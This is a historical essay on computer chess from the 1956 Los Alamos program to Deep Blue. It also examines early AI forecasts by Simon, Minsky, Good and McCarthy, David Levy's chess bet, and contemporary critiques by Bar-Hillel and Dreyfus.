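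Selective (Type B) programs stayed competitive for years after the 1960s. Chaos, for example, tied for first place in 1980 before losing a playoff. Ensmenger therefore dates the shift to full searches too early when he writes that minimax so dominated competitions by the end of the 1960s that programmers had effectively abandoned everything else. Type B programs also use minimax on the moves they keep, so its dominance doesn't show that programmers had abandoned selective search. Ensmenger is more convincing when he argues that programmers liked full searches because these were simple to write and hard to break, and let them improve one part, such as the evaluation function, without changing the rest.

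### The first programs, 1956 to 1962

Alan Turing simulated a chess program by hand in the early 1950s, and in 1956 a group at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico got one running on a computer, the MANIAC I. To save time, they used a six-by-six board without bishops. The program searched every move four plies deep, took about 12 minutes per move, and beat a person who had learned the game a week earlier.

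Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM wrote the first program to play the full game, which ran on an IBM 704 in 1957, and described it in print in 1958. It was a Type B program. In each position it chose seven plausible moves and followed them for four plies, which gave 7<sup>4</sup> = 2,401 end positions instead of the 1.5 million in a full search. It never examined the eighth move on its list, even if that was the best one. The program took about eight minutes per move and played like a weak amateur.

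The program that Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1958, which ran on RAND's Johnniac computer, was even more selective. It proposed moves that served particular goals, such as keeping the king safe or controlling the center. It played poorly, and its most lasting contribution to computer chess was an early form of alpha-beta pruning.

None of these programs had a rating. In 1959 five MIT freshmen, including Alan Kotok, began writing another based on McCarthy's research. By the time they graduated in 1962 it could beat amateurs, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, which doesn't say how good the amateurs were.

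McCarthy took the Kotok program to Stanford and improved its search. At the end of 1966 it began a four-game, nine-month match against a program from Kronrod's institute in Moscow. Kotok's program searched only selected moves, while the Soviet program searched all of them. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kotok McCarthy Program* reports that the Soviet program won 3–1, although its computer, an M-20, was slower than Stanford's IBM 7090. Four games are too few to settle much, but faster hardware can't explain the Soviet win.

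### Mac Hack

Ratings make the later programs easier to judge. The US Chess Federation groups players into classes of 200 points. Class D runs from 1200 to 1399, C starts at 1400, B at 1600 and A at 1800. Experts start at 2000 and masters at 2200. In the Elo system, a player whose opponent is *D* points stronger should score on average 1 / (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. This is 0.24 against an opponent 200 points stronger and 0.09 against one 400 points stronger.

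Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, looked at Kotok's program in 1966 and decided he could do better. He gave his own program, Mac Hack, about fifty heuristics drawn from his knowledge of the game. It also stored the values of positions it had already examined in a table, so it did not have to search them again when a different order of moves led to them. The program ran on a PDP-6, and Greenblatt entered it in tournaments as "Robert Q.", according to CASTAC, an anthropology blog.

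In January 1967 the Greenblatt program became the first to play in a tournament against people. It lost four games, drew one and got a provisional rating of 1239. A chess magazine, in a report reprinted in Chess for All Ages (2017), called the computer "a beginner" that could find pretty combinations but was very weak in the endgame and extremely erratic. Later that year it won the class D trophy at a Massachusetts amateur tournament. It also beat Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence research, in 1967. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, judged it the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game.

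Reported ratings for Mac Hack range from 1400 to 1820. The Computer History Museum gives 1400. Jonathan Schaeffer, writing for ChessBase, quotes Greenblatt's recollection that its official rating was 1523 and that it once performed at 1820 over a tournament. The 1820 figure comes from its best tournament, and a few good games can produce a result that high. A rating of about 1400 to 1500, the strength of a modest club player, fits the rest of the record better.

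### Northwestern's programs

Slate and Atkin's program won all three of its games at the first US computer championship, in 1970, in a field of six programs. Schaeffer estimates that the best programs were then rated about 1400. The writer George R. R. Martin, a Northwestern graduate who knew the programmers, called their computer a "fish", chess slang for a bad player, and reported that people regularly beat it. So the best programs had hardly improved in the three years after Mac Hack's first tournament.

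They did not improve much in the next few years either. In *CHESS 4.5*, Frey describes the early 1970s as a time of high expectations and relatively little progress. Then in July 1976 Chess 4.5 entered the class B section of a tournament in California and won all five of its games, against opponents rated from 1693 to 1784. Slate and Atkin, who had considered it a class C player, were more surprised than anybody.

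This result is close to an experiment on the effect of computer speed, because the program was the same version that had competed in 1975 and only the computer was new. But the program had hardly played against people on the older computer, so the only baseline for the five games is a poor one, the programmers' own modest opinion of their work.

In February 1977 the program ran on a still faster machine at the Minnesota Open, where it played experts and strong class A players. It averaged 96 seconds per move in beating Charles Fenner, rated 2016, and Frey considered the game one of the best a computer had ever played. Six weeks later it lost clearly to David Levy, a Scottish International Master who had bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. Frey thought Levy had exploited its inability to make long-range plans.

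Two of its most impressive wins came under conditions that favored the computer. In September 1977 the next version, Chess 4.6, beat the grandmaster Michael Stean (rated 2485), who called the computer a genius during the game. They were playing speed chess, with five minutes on Stean's clock for the whole game, and having no time to check for tactical errors hurts a person more than a computer. In May 1978 the program beat Walter Browne, the US champion, while he was playing 43 other people at the same time. It also had more time than usual to calculate, because it could work while Browne was at the other boards.

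| Program | Year | Computer | Search | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 1956 | MANIAC I | every move, four plies, reduced board | beat a novice |
| Bernstein | 1957–58 | IBM 704 | seven moves per position, four plies | weak amateur, no rating |
| Newell, Shaw and Simon | 1958 | Johnniac | selective, guided by goals | poor, no rating |
| Kotok–McCarthy | 1962–67 | IBM 7090 | selective | beat amateurs; lost 3–1 to the Soviet program |
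| Mac Hack | 1967 | PDP-6 | selective, about 10 positions a second | about 1400 to 1500 |
| Chess 3.0 | 1970 | CDC 6400 | selective | about 1400 |
| Chess 4.5 | 1977 | Cyber 176 | every move | about 2000 |

Part of the jump after 1973 came from better software. Monroe Newborn, who organized the 1970 championship, credits iterative deepening with raising programs from about weak class A to almost master level in a year or two. Frey mentions both improvements in the program and more powerful computers. Since software and hardware both changed within a few years, we can't tell from the tournament results how much each contributed.

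### What a fair observer could have concluded

In 1957 an observer could have concluded that a computer could play chess. One program had beaten a novice on a small board, and another was just beginning to play the full game, slowly and badly. Programs had no ratings, so there was no rate of progress to extrapolate. Shannon had already published figures showing how quickly the work grows with search depth. Anyone who expected a champion program soon had to expect either an enormous increase in speed or an undiscovered way of selecting moves.

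In the decade to 1967, chess programs improved from novices to modest club players. The world champion was still rated roughly 1,200 points above the program Mac Hack, a gap at which the rating formula predicts that the program would score about one point in a thousand games. An observer at the time could reasonably have expected programs to keep improving, but had little basis for saying they were close to the champion's level.

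In 1977, a program rated about 2000 would still have scored fewer than two points in a hundred games against the champion, Anatoly Karpov, who was rated about 2700. But it had gained perhaps 500 points in ten years, and at that rate it would close the remaining gap of 700 points in 14 years, around 1991. This is a rough calculation, and progress could stop for years at a time, as it had in the early 1970s. Frey wrote that the program's strength in early 1976, which its programmers put at about 1800, did not support claims that a machine would soon be world champion. Still, there was now a method that improved with faster computers, and computers were getting faster every year. An observer in 1977 could reasonably have expected a computer champion before the end of the century.

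### Deep Blue

The remaining progress took 20 years. Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, and Deep Thought, which graduate students built at Carnegie Mellon University, passed a rating of 2500 in 1989. Ken Thompson, who had built Belle with Joe Condon, wrote in a preface to a book on these machines that they held no real secrets and were "intensive applications of technology and known techniques" (Thompson, 1990).

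IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team, and their next machine, Deep Blue, beat Kasparov in May 1997. It was an IBM RS/6000 SP computer with 30 processors and 480 special chips that Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed to generate moves and score positions. Together they examined up to about 200 million positions a second, roughly 55,000 times as many as Northwestern's program in 1978. (Ensmenger gives a million a second, which is far too low.)

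By the formula for perfect pruning, a machine this fast can search every move to 12 plies in three minutes, but not to 13. Ensmenger says Deep Blue's trees averaged 17 to 18 plies, which probably includes forcing lines it followed beyond its basic search. So it was not a pure Type A program. It also had a much richer evaluation function than Shannon's, with thousands of features, and a library of openings that grandmasters had helped prepare. The hardware let it use all this knowledge without losing much speed.

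Search could take chess programs this far because of several features of the game:

- Both players have complete information. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players can't see each other's pieces, a program would have to search from every position the opponent might have.
- The rules are exact. When a program tries a move in memory, it gets precisely the position that the move would produce on the board, so it can look 12 plies ahead without its predictions drifting away from the real game.
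- The moves are discrete. A player has about 35 of them to choose from, and nobody has to decide how finely to divide a continuous range of actions.
- The result is clear. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so programmers can test a change by playing games with and without it.
- Playing strength grows with computer speed. With good pruning, a computer about six times as fast can search one ply deeper, and for decades each extra ply made programs noticeably stronger. Chess programmers could therefore improve their results by getting a faster machine, even in years when they had no new ideas.

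## The forecasts of 1957 to 1973 and what they rested on

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. Simon made the prediction in a talk to the Operations Research Society of America that he had written with Allen Newell, and they published it early in 1958. Over the next fifteen years other researchers forecast much more than a chess champion, and a few expected machines to match people at nearly everything before the end of the century.

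### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon's audience used mathematics to help managers with tasks such as scheduling production. He told them that their methods worked only for well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved with a known, practical calculation. Most of an executive's problems are ill-structured. Some involve words rather than numbers, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Some have vague goals, such as improving a school system. Others have no known practical method of calculation. Simon said that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems too, by using heuristics.

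He also listed his evidence, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes. His main example was the Logic Theorist. He added a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several that could handle "the rudiments of chess". A manufacturer was using a computer to design small electric motors to customers' specifications. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and someone whose judgment Simon trusted had told him the music was aesthetically interesting. Simon warned that there were still very few successes like these.

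From this evidence, and from the speed of research, he predicted that within ten years:

1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

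(Conversable Economist's version of the fourth prediction stops at "qualitative statements". That would make it almost trivial, since psychologists already had plenty of theories like that.)

This evidence was limited because a problem can be ill-structured in several ways, and Simon's programs had dealt with only some of them. The Logic Theorist worked without numbers or a fixed calculation, but it did not have to decide what counted as a proof. For everything else on the list except the music, a person had likewise decided in advance what counted as a right letter, a won game or an acceptable motor. So Simon had some reason to expect progress in chess and theorem proving, where the goal is exact, but much less reason to expect it in executive decisions. He also had little basis for judging the speed of research, since the Logic Theorist had been running for only about a year.

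### How the four predictions turned out

None of the four predictions came true by 1967. A few months after Deep Blue's victory, Sullivan looked for the developments that came closest to fulfilling them (*Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, 1997). The table uses his matches, but its verdicts on music and psychology are harsher than his.

| Prediction | Closest match | Delay after 1967 |
|---|---|---|
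| Chess champion | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 30 years |
| Important new theorem | A program proves that Robbins algebras are Boolean, 1996 | 29 years, if the proof alone is enough |
| Music that critics value | No agreed date | Cannot be scored |
| Most theories in psychology | None | Not met |

The chess match was not for the official title, but almost everybody considered Kasparov the best player in the world, so it seems fair to count it.

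The theorem is a less certain match. Herbert Robbins, a mathematician at Harvard, posed the problem in the 1930s, and some of the best mathematicians of the century failed to solve it. Software from Argonne National Laboratory found a proof, but Robbins had already stated the theorem, so the program did not discover it. A strict reading, which requires a machine to both discover and prove the theorem, would move the date into the 2020s. Sullivan also mentions the four-color theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1976 by having a computer check many cases, but people did much of the thinking.

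Simon and Newell didn't say which critics, or how many, had to accept the music, and Sullivan could only ask the other readers of his mailing list for suggestions. He also found the psychology prediction hard to assess. He noted that computer models of thought had become influential, but that falls well short of the "most theories" in the prediction.

### Simon's defense

In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist in Buffalo, emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared in print (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon replied about an hour later with the reference, and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that in the equivalent position he "would make them again, and for the same reasons", then joked about people who never seem to learn.

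His forecasts deserve some credit. Computers did eventually beat the best chess player and prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, and this was not obvious in advance. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference still could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player.

But Simon predicted that these things would happen within ten years, not just eventually, and the two clearest cases took about forty. Anyone who had used his date to plan a career or a research budget would have been badly misled. His evidence was a few promising programs, which would have supported "within forty years" just as well as "within ten".

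Simon had another defense, which Hans Berliner, a chess master and programmer who studied at Carnegie, describes in a memoir on the Chess Programming Wiki. Whenever Berliner raised the subject in later years, Simon answered that such predictions were important because they galvanized the field toward certain goals, and he would mention Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. Carnegie did become a center of computer chess, and Berliner went there at Simon's suggestion. But Berliner had laughed at the prediction when he heard of it, and he says that Greenblatt's program encouraged him to write his own. Simon could also have set the same goals without a deadline, since Leonardo's drawings had none.

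### Forecasts of machines that could do everything

In the same 1957 talk, Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would be able to handle the full range of problems that people had applied their minds to. He gave no date, so nobody can score this claim.

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted the essay in a 1965 book, so many writers date the forecast to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker, thinks people exaggerate this one. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in several kinds of work, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant machines as capable as humans.

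This seems too kind to Simon, because people can have a comparative advantage at work that machines do better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or clear two plots of rough ground, while a person can process 10 invoices or clear one plot. The machine is better at both jobs, but each plot it clears means 50 fewer invoices processed, while each plot the person clears means only 10 fewer, so it makes sense for the person to clear the ground. Simon was explaining why people would still have jobs in 1980, and he could do that without taking back his claim about what machines would be able to do. That claim was wrong, because in 1979 one of the most advanced robots in the world needed five hours to cross a room.

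The first jobs Simon listed for people in this passage were those that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as some manual work and operating earth-moving equipment. He also listed some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. So in 1960 Simon, one of the field's greatest optimists, already expected machines to have their smallest advantage in physical work that most people can learn to do. He was partly right about the order in which machines would take over jobs, although he was wrong about the date.

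Marvin Minsky was more cautious at first. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation machines would be capable of nearly everything the human intellect can do, and that researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of artificial intelligence. He pointed to machines that played games and learned to play them, and to others that handled abstract mathematical problems and ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the field missed it by a wide margin.

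The British mathematician I. J. Good made so many forecasts that one can watch his date move:

- In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means some time between 1972 and 1989.
- In 1962 he chose 1978, and put the cost at roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.
- In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century.
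- In 1970 he expected this machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

In 1962 Good's date was 16 years away, and eight years later it was 24 years away.

### The forecast in *Life*

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, the robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell jokes, and within months it would educate itself to the level of a genius. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little optimistic and said they would need 15 years.

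Minsky denied saying it. According to two histories of the field that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky wrote a rebuttal soon after the article appeared, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky still called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at the institute, said that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office although nobody had demonstrated the robot for him. The staff were changing computer systems during his visit.

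Darrach made other verifiable mistakes. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. These mistakes don't prove that he invented the quotation, and Minsky had reason to disown it once it looked foolish. But Darrach is too unreliable a source for the quotation to count as Minsky's forecast. Minsky's 1967 statement, which is in his own words, is enough to show his optimism.

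### More cautious researchers

Minsky later said that in 1970 he really agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest printed version of this remark that Muehlhauser found is from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. The next year he gave the same range for domestic robots.

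McCarthy's forecast allowed any date from 1982 to 2477, so it was hard to get wrong, but he made it that wide because he thought AI needed new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish between work that needs only effort and work that needs new insights. People can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but they can't estimate when somebody will have an idea, especially if they don't know what the idea is about.

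McCarthy had been less careful earlier. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that when McCarthy founded the Stanford laboratory in 1963, he aimed to have a machine with full intelligence within ten years, which seemed plausible at the time. Moravec's account is secondhand, since he arrived there years later. But McCarthy himself said in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than the founders had thought. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were similar to Simon's and Minsky's.

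Claude Shannon, who had proposed chess as a starting point for machine intelligence, made more cautious forecasts. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually difficult for computers, and that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer from any that existed. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever arrived.

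On the same panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories. McCarthy told him that his general picture of the field was "almost completely false" because he had not accounted for how fast things were changing. Minsky offered to bet that even the IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. "These are nice bets," Pierce answered, "but how long do we have to wait?" He admitted that he was no expert on computers but remained unpersuaded.

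A few famous names can't show what most researchers thought. The earliest survey is from 1972, when Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, questioned 67 British and American computer scientists working in the field or close to it. He published the results in 1973. This is when they expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding):

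| Expected wait | Dates | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | by 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| more than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% |

If the middle group's answers were spread evenly over its 30-year range, the median forecast was about 2014. A quarter of the respondents were as hopeful as Minsky had been in 1967, but a larger share expected to wait more than 50 years. The survey followed several years of disappointing results, and researchers might have answered more hopefully in 1962. Michie also doesn't seem to have asked respondents how confident they were.

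### David Levy's bet

McCarthy was much more precise about chess. In August 1968 he attended a workshop in Edinburgh, where he played a friendly game at a party against David Levy, the 23-year-old Scottish champion. Levy won, and by his account in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), McCarthy then said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years.

Levy thought this was nonsense. A few weeks earlier he had easily beaten the program that Alan Kotok and his fellow students had written at MIT. He earned £895 a year as a programming assistant in Glasgow, and he offered to bet £500. McCarthy called over to Michie, who was hosting the party, and Michie asked for half of the bet. They shook hands and never wrote anything down. Levy would win if no program had beaten him in a match by the end of August 1978.

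More people joined the bet later. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, offered to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy said this would be unfair to Papert and accepted £250 on the original terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program called COKO, put up another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, with a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop. By then £1,250 was at stake, and Levy was still completely confident.

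In 1973 Levy wrote that he would win even if the bet ran for another ten years. He was right about that, but too confident in adding that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that until 1977 no program was good enough for a formal match, and that Chess 4.5 changed his mind. He beat it in April 1977.

The deciding match began on August 26, 1978, at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, against the newer Chess 4.7 on a Cyber 176. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records all the games:

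| Game | Result | Score (Levy–program) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw in 64 moves | ½–½ |
| 2 | Levy wins | 1½–½ |
| 3 | Levy wins | 2½–½ |
| 4 | Chess 4.7 wins | 2½–1½ |
| 5 | Levy wins | 3½–1½ |

In the first game the program reached a winning position but played the endgame badly, and Levy drew. In the fourth he tried a risky opening and lost, which made Chess 4.7 the first program to beat a master in a game at tournament speed. The program scored 30% in the match, which by the Elo formula puts it about 150 points below Levy, although five games are a small sample. Levy wrote afterward that the program was far stronger than he had thought possible in 1968.

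Michie, McCarthy and Papert paid promptly. In a February 1979 letter, reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* page, Levy reported that Kozdrowicki had not paid and was not responding helpfully to calls or letters.

Levy won a second bet in 1984, against Cray Blitz. Deep Thought finally beat him 4–0 in December 1989, when he had not played serious chess for more than ten years. This took about twice as long as McCarthy had forecast, a much smaller error than Simon's. McCarthy made his forecast ten years after Simon and chose an easier target than the world champion. He also had some idea of how much programs had to improve. In 1968 the best program was rated about 1450 and Levy would soon reach about 2350, a gap of roughly 900 points. By 1978 programs had gained well over half of those points.

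No forecast of general intelligence had such clear terms, because nobody had a rating for it or could arrange a match to settle whether a machine had it.

### What later reviews found

Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for machines with human abilities. They reduced each of these to a single year. Fifty-year gaps between forecasts were common. The most popular choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 forecasts they attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. The popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying seems unfair, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts they tested fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

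Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column recording whether a forecast relied on expert authority as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Good and Moravec, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong's new analysis showed clear differences: 54% of forecasts by researchers who specialized in general intelligence were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. After the correction, forecasts still favored dates about 20 years away, except those by people outside AI and futurism.

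This database is a poor guide to opinion in the 1950s and 1960s. In an edited version of 65 individual forecasts, Muehlhauser counted only five by the earliest AI scientists. MIRI, the research institute behind the original collection, warns that people who thought AI was near were probably more likely to say so in public. Armstrong and Sotala also reduced surveys to their medians, so 67 answers could count for no more than one person's guess.

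Muehlhauser, who read the old texts instead of counting them, concluded that the excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, that some of the best-known forecasts were less extreme than their reputation, and that most early publications in the field didn't mention dates at all. He guessed that if he had studied the question at the time for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might have believed them, but that after more than 40 hours he would have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. This is not strong evidence, since he knew how the forecasts had turned out, but Shannon and Pierce did reach their more cautious views in the early 1960s, when the field had few failures to learn from.

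### Whether chess caused the optimism

When Simon spoke in 1957, the best result in computer chess was a win over a novice on a reduced board. This doesn't fit the common story that early success at chess convinced researchers that general intelligence was close. Berliner remembered the forecast as resting on the chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote at RAND, and thought that program too weak to justify it. But he also put the talk in the wrong year, and Simon's text gives chess only half a sentence of the evidence. Simon's case rested mostly on the Logic Theorist and would be about as strong without the mention of chess.

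Simon and Newell valued the Logic Theorist for its proofs, but they were also using it to predict how people behave when they solve problems. Simon told his audience that research was "dissolving the mystery" of how people deal with ill-structured problems. If he was right, the same theory should eventually cover chess, music and management. This was probably the most important reason for his confidence, and it would also explain why he made a prediction about psychology. Other researchers seem to have shared the hope. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, most of them expected to find out how people think within years.

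Checkers gave more reason for optimism than chess, because Samuel's program learned. Minsky's 1967 list began with machines that play games and learn to play them, but it also included mathematics and language. Good, who did not start from games, wrote in 1962 that the main problem was perhaps to match the potential of a small lizard's brain, although a lizard is "totally unable to play draughts" (the British name for checkers). He expected the step from a lizard's brain to a baby's to be mostly a matter of expense, after which people could educate the machine.

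The optimists were writing as computers became faster and cheaper, and McCarthy complained that Pierce reasoned from the computers of 1961. But the optimists didn't usually calculate dates from hardware. Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that even an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Moravec and others later made forecasts by extrapolating computer power. The Shakey project began only in 1966, too late to explain most of the optimism, and contributed to it mainly through coverage in *Life*.

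Chess played a role mainly because of what people believed about it. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the first researchers were convinced that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, and that they could isolate these in chess "as easily as anyplace else". This belief made chess a natural milestone for forecasts. It also meant that researchers could study another task instead, and Newell and Simon had put chess aside for logic before they had any results.

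The timing of the forecasts suggests that success at chess did not drive them. The boldest ones did not come in the late 1970s, when programs began to beat strong players. The database contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three were extrapolations of computer power. In 1977, the year Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open, McCarthy told a reporter to expect a wait of five to 500 years.

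## Objections raised at the time

Simon's 1957 talk drew a published objection the next year. Besides making forecasts, Simon had said that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". Richard Bellman, the mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, wrote that it was irresponsible to use these words about machines without carefully defining them. Simon and Newell replied that they had given no special explanations because they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote both letters in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

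The reply is clear, but it makes the claim harder to defend. If a child has learned the letter A, we expect her to recognize it on a cereal box and in her grandmother's handwriting. The learning program on Simon's list could tell an O from an A. Simon could easily have given Bellman a definition, for instance that a program learns if it makes fewer errors with practice. The program would probably have met that definition, but the audience would also have seen how far such learning was from a child's.

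Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at MIT, made much the same complaint in the 1970s. He wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He thought the General Problem Solver should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Dreyfus quotes him with approval in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the third edition of his 1972 book.

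### Bar-Hillel and the first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, saw the field's early progress stall. Programmers soon got computers to replace words with their equivalents from a stored dictionary, and many researchers felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel wrote that they had solved a large number of problems, but "just the simplest ones", and that the few remaining ones were "very hard indeed". One of these was choosing the right meaning of a word from its context. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the research in ten years without getting good automatic translation. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) treated this history as typical of AI as a whole.

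The mistake of treating an early success as measured progress toward a distant goal is now called the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus used the name in his 1972 book, and *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits it to Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus had already objected to an example of it in 1965. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree had made progress toward reaching the moon.

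Let *C*(*n*) be the effort needed to solve a problem of difficulty *n*. Solving a small problem *s* gives us only *C*(*s*). It is an error to predict from this alone when somebody will solve a large problem *L*, because we also need the ratio *C*(*L*)/*C*(*s*).

Suppose a chess program can search four plies in the time allowed, its programmer wants it to search twelve, and computers double in speed every two years. The program seems to be a third of the way there, but the wait depends on how quickly the work grows:

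| How the work grows | Work for 12 plies compared with 4 | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the depth | 3 times | about 3 years |
| Six times for each extra ply | about 1.7 million times | about 41 years |
| Nobody knows | unknown | no estimate possible |

By the 1970s, programmers could reasonably extrapolate from progress in chess programs with good pruning, but forecasters of general intelligence had no comparable basis for their predictions.

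A forecast that rests on the fallacy may still come true. In June 1963 Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University, who built learning machines called perceptrons out of simplified artificial neurons, announced a machine that would type out any conversation as a secretary would. He expected it to be working by fall. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that such machines usually did well on very simple problems but deteriorated very rapidly as the tasks got harder. Minsky thus recognized this kind of problem in a rival's work, though in 1967 he had expected researchers to solve artificial intelligence within a generation. Computers do now transcribe conversations, using much larger networks of artificial neurons, but this took about half a century longer than Rosenblatt had announced.

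### Dreyfus on how people play chess

In 1964 RAND, where the Logic Theorist had first run, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant on artificial intelligence research. His report compared the field to alchemy. Alchemists had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and then spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold.

Dreyfus drew much of his case from chess. In one of Newell and Simon's transcripts, a player notices that an opposing rook is undefended and then works through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called the first part "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and argued that programs could only count out. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves believed that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus thought this was far too few for the player to have found the rook by checking one possibility after another.

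Dreyfus thought the idea that the player had been counting out unconsciously raised more problems than it solved. If unconscious counting were fast and accurate, it would not stop at the rook and leave the player to do the rest slowly and awkwardly. If it were inadequate, the player would gain nothing by switching to a conscious version of the same process. Dreyfus concluded that skilled players see the board as a whole. In his view, pieces at the edge of their attention make one area look weak or promising, much as the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a facade because we are vaguely aware of the rooms behind it. In the 1972 book he added support from Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess master, who wrote that an experienced player sees an organized pattern instead of scattered squares and pieces.

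Dreyfus's description of skilled play is plausible, but his argument about unconscious counting is weaker. A brain could use a quick, rough calculation to pick out an area of the board and a slower one to check it. Dreyfus conceded in 1972 that he had not ruled this out and said only that the burden of proof was on the other side.

He went on to divide intelligent activity into four areas, and said what a digital computer could do in each:

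| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | good |
| Everyday activity without exact rules | natural language, riddles, recognizing varied patterns | none |
| Simple formal systems | nim, checkers, elementary logic | good |
| Complex formal systems | chess, Go | slight |

Chess has exact rules, but Dreyfus thought a program would need something like human perception to avoid the combinatorial explosion. He also thought real progress in the second and fourth areas would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion.

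### The game against Mac Hack

In the same report, Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He also told how a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960, a story that the *New Yorker* repeated. His claim about amateur chess was doubtful even in 1965, since Bernstein's program had played like a weak amateur and Kotok's could reportedly beat amateurs by 1962.

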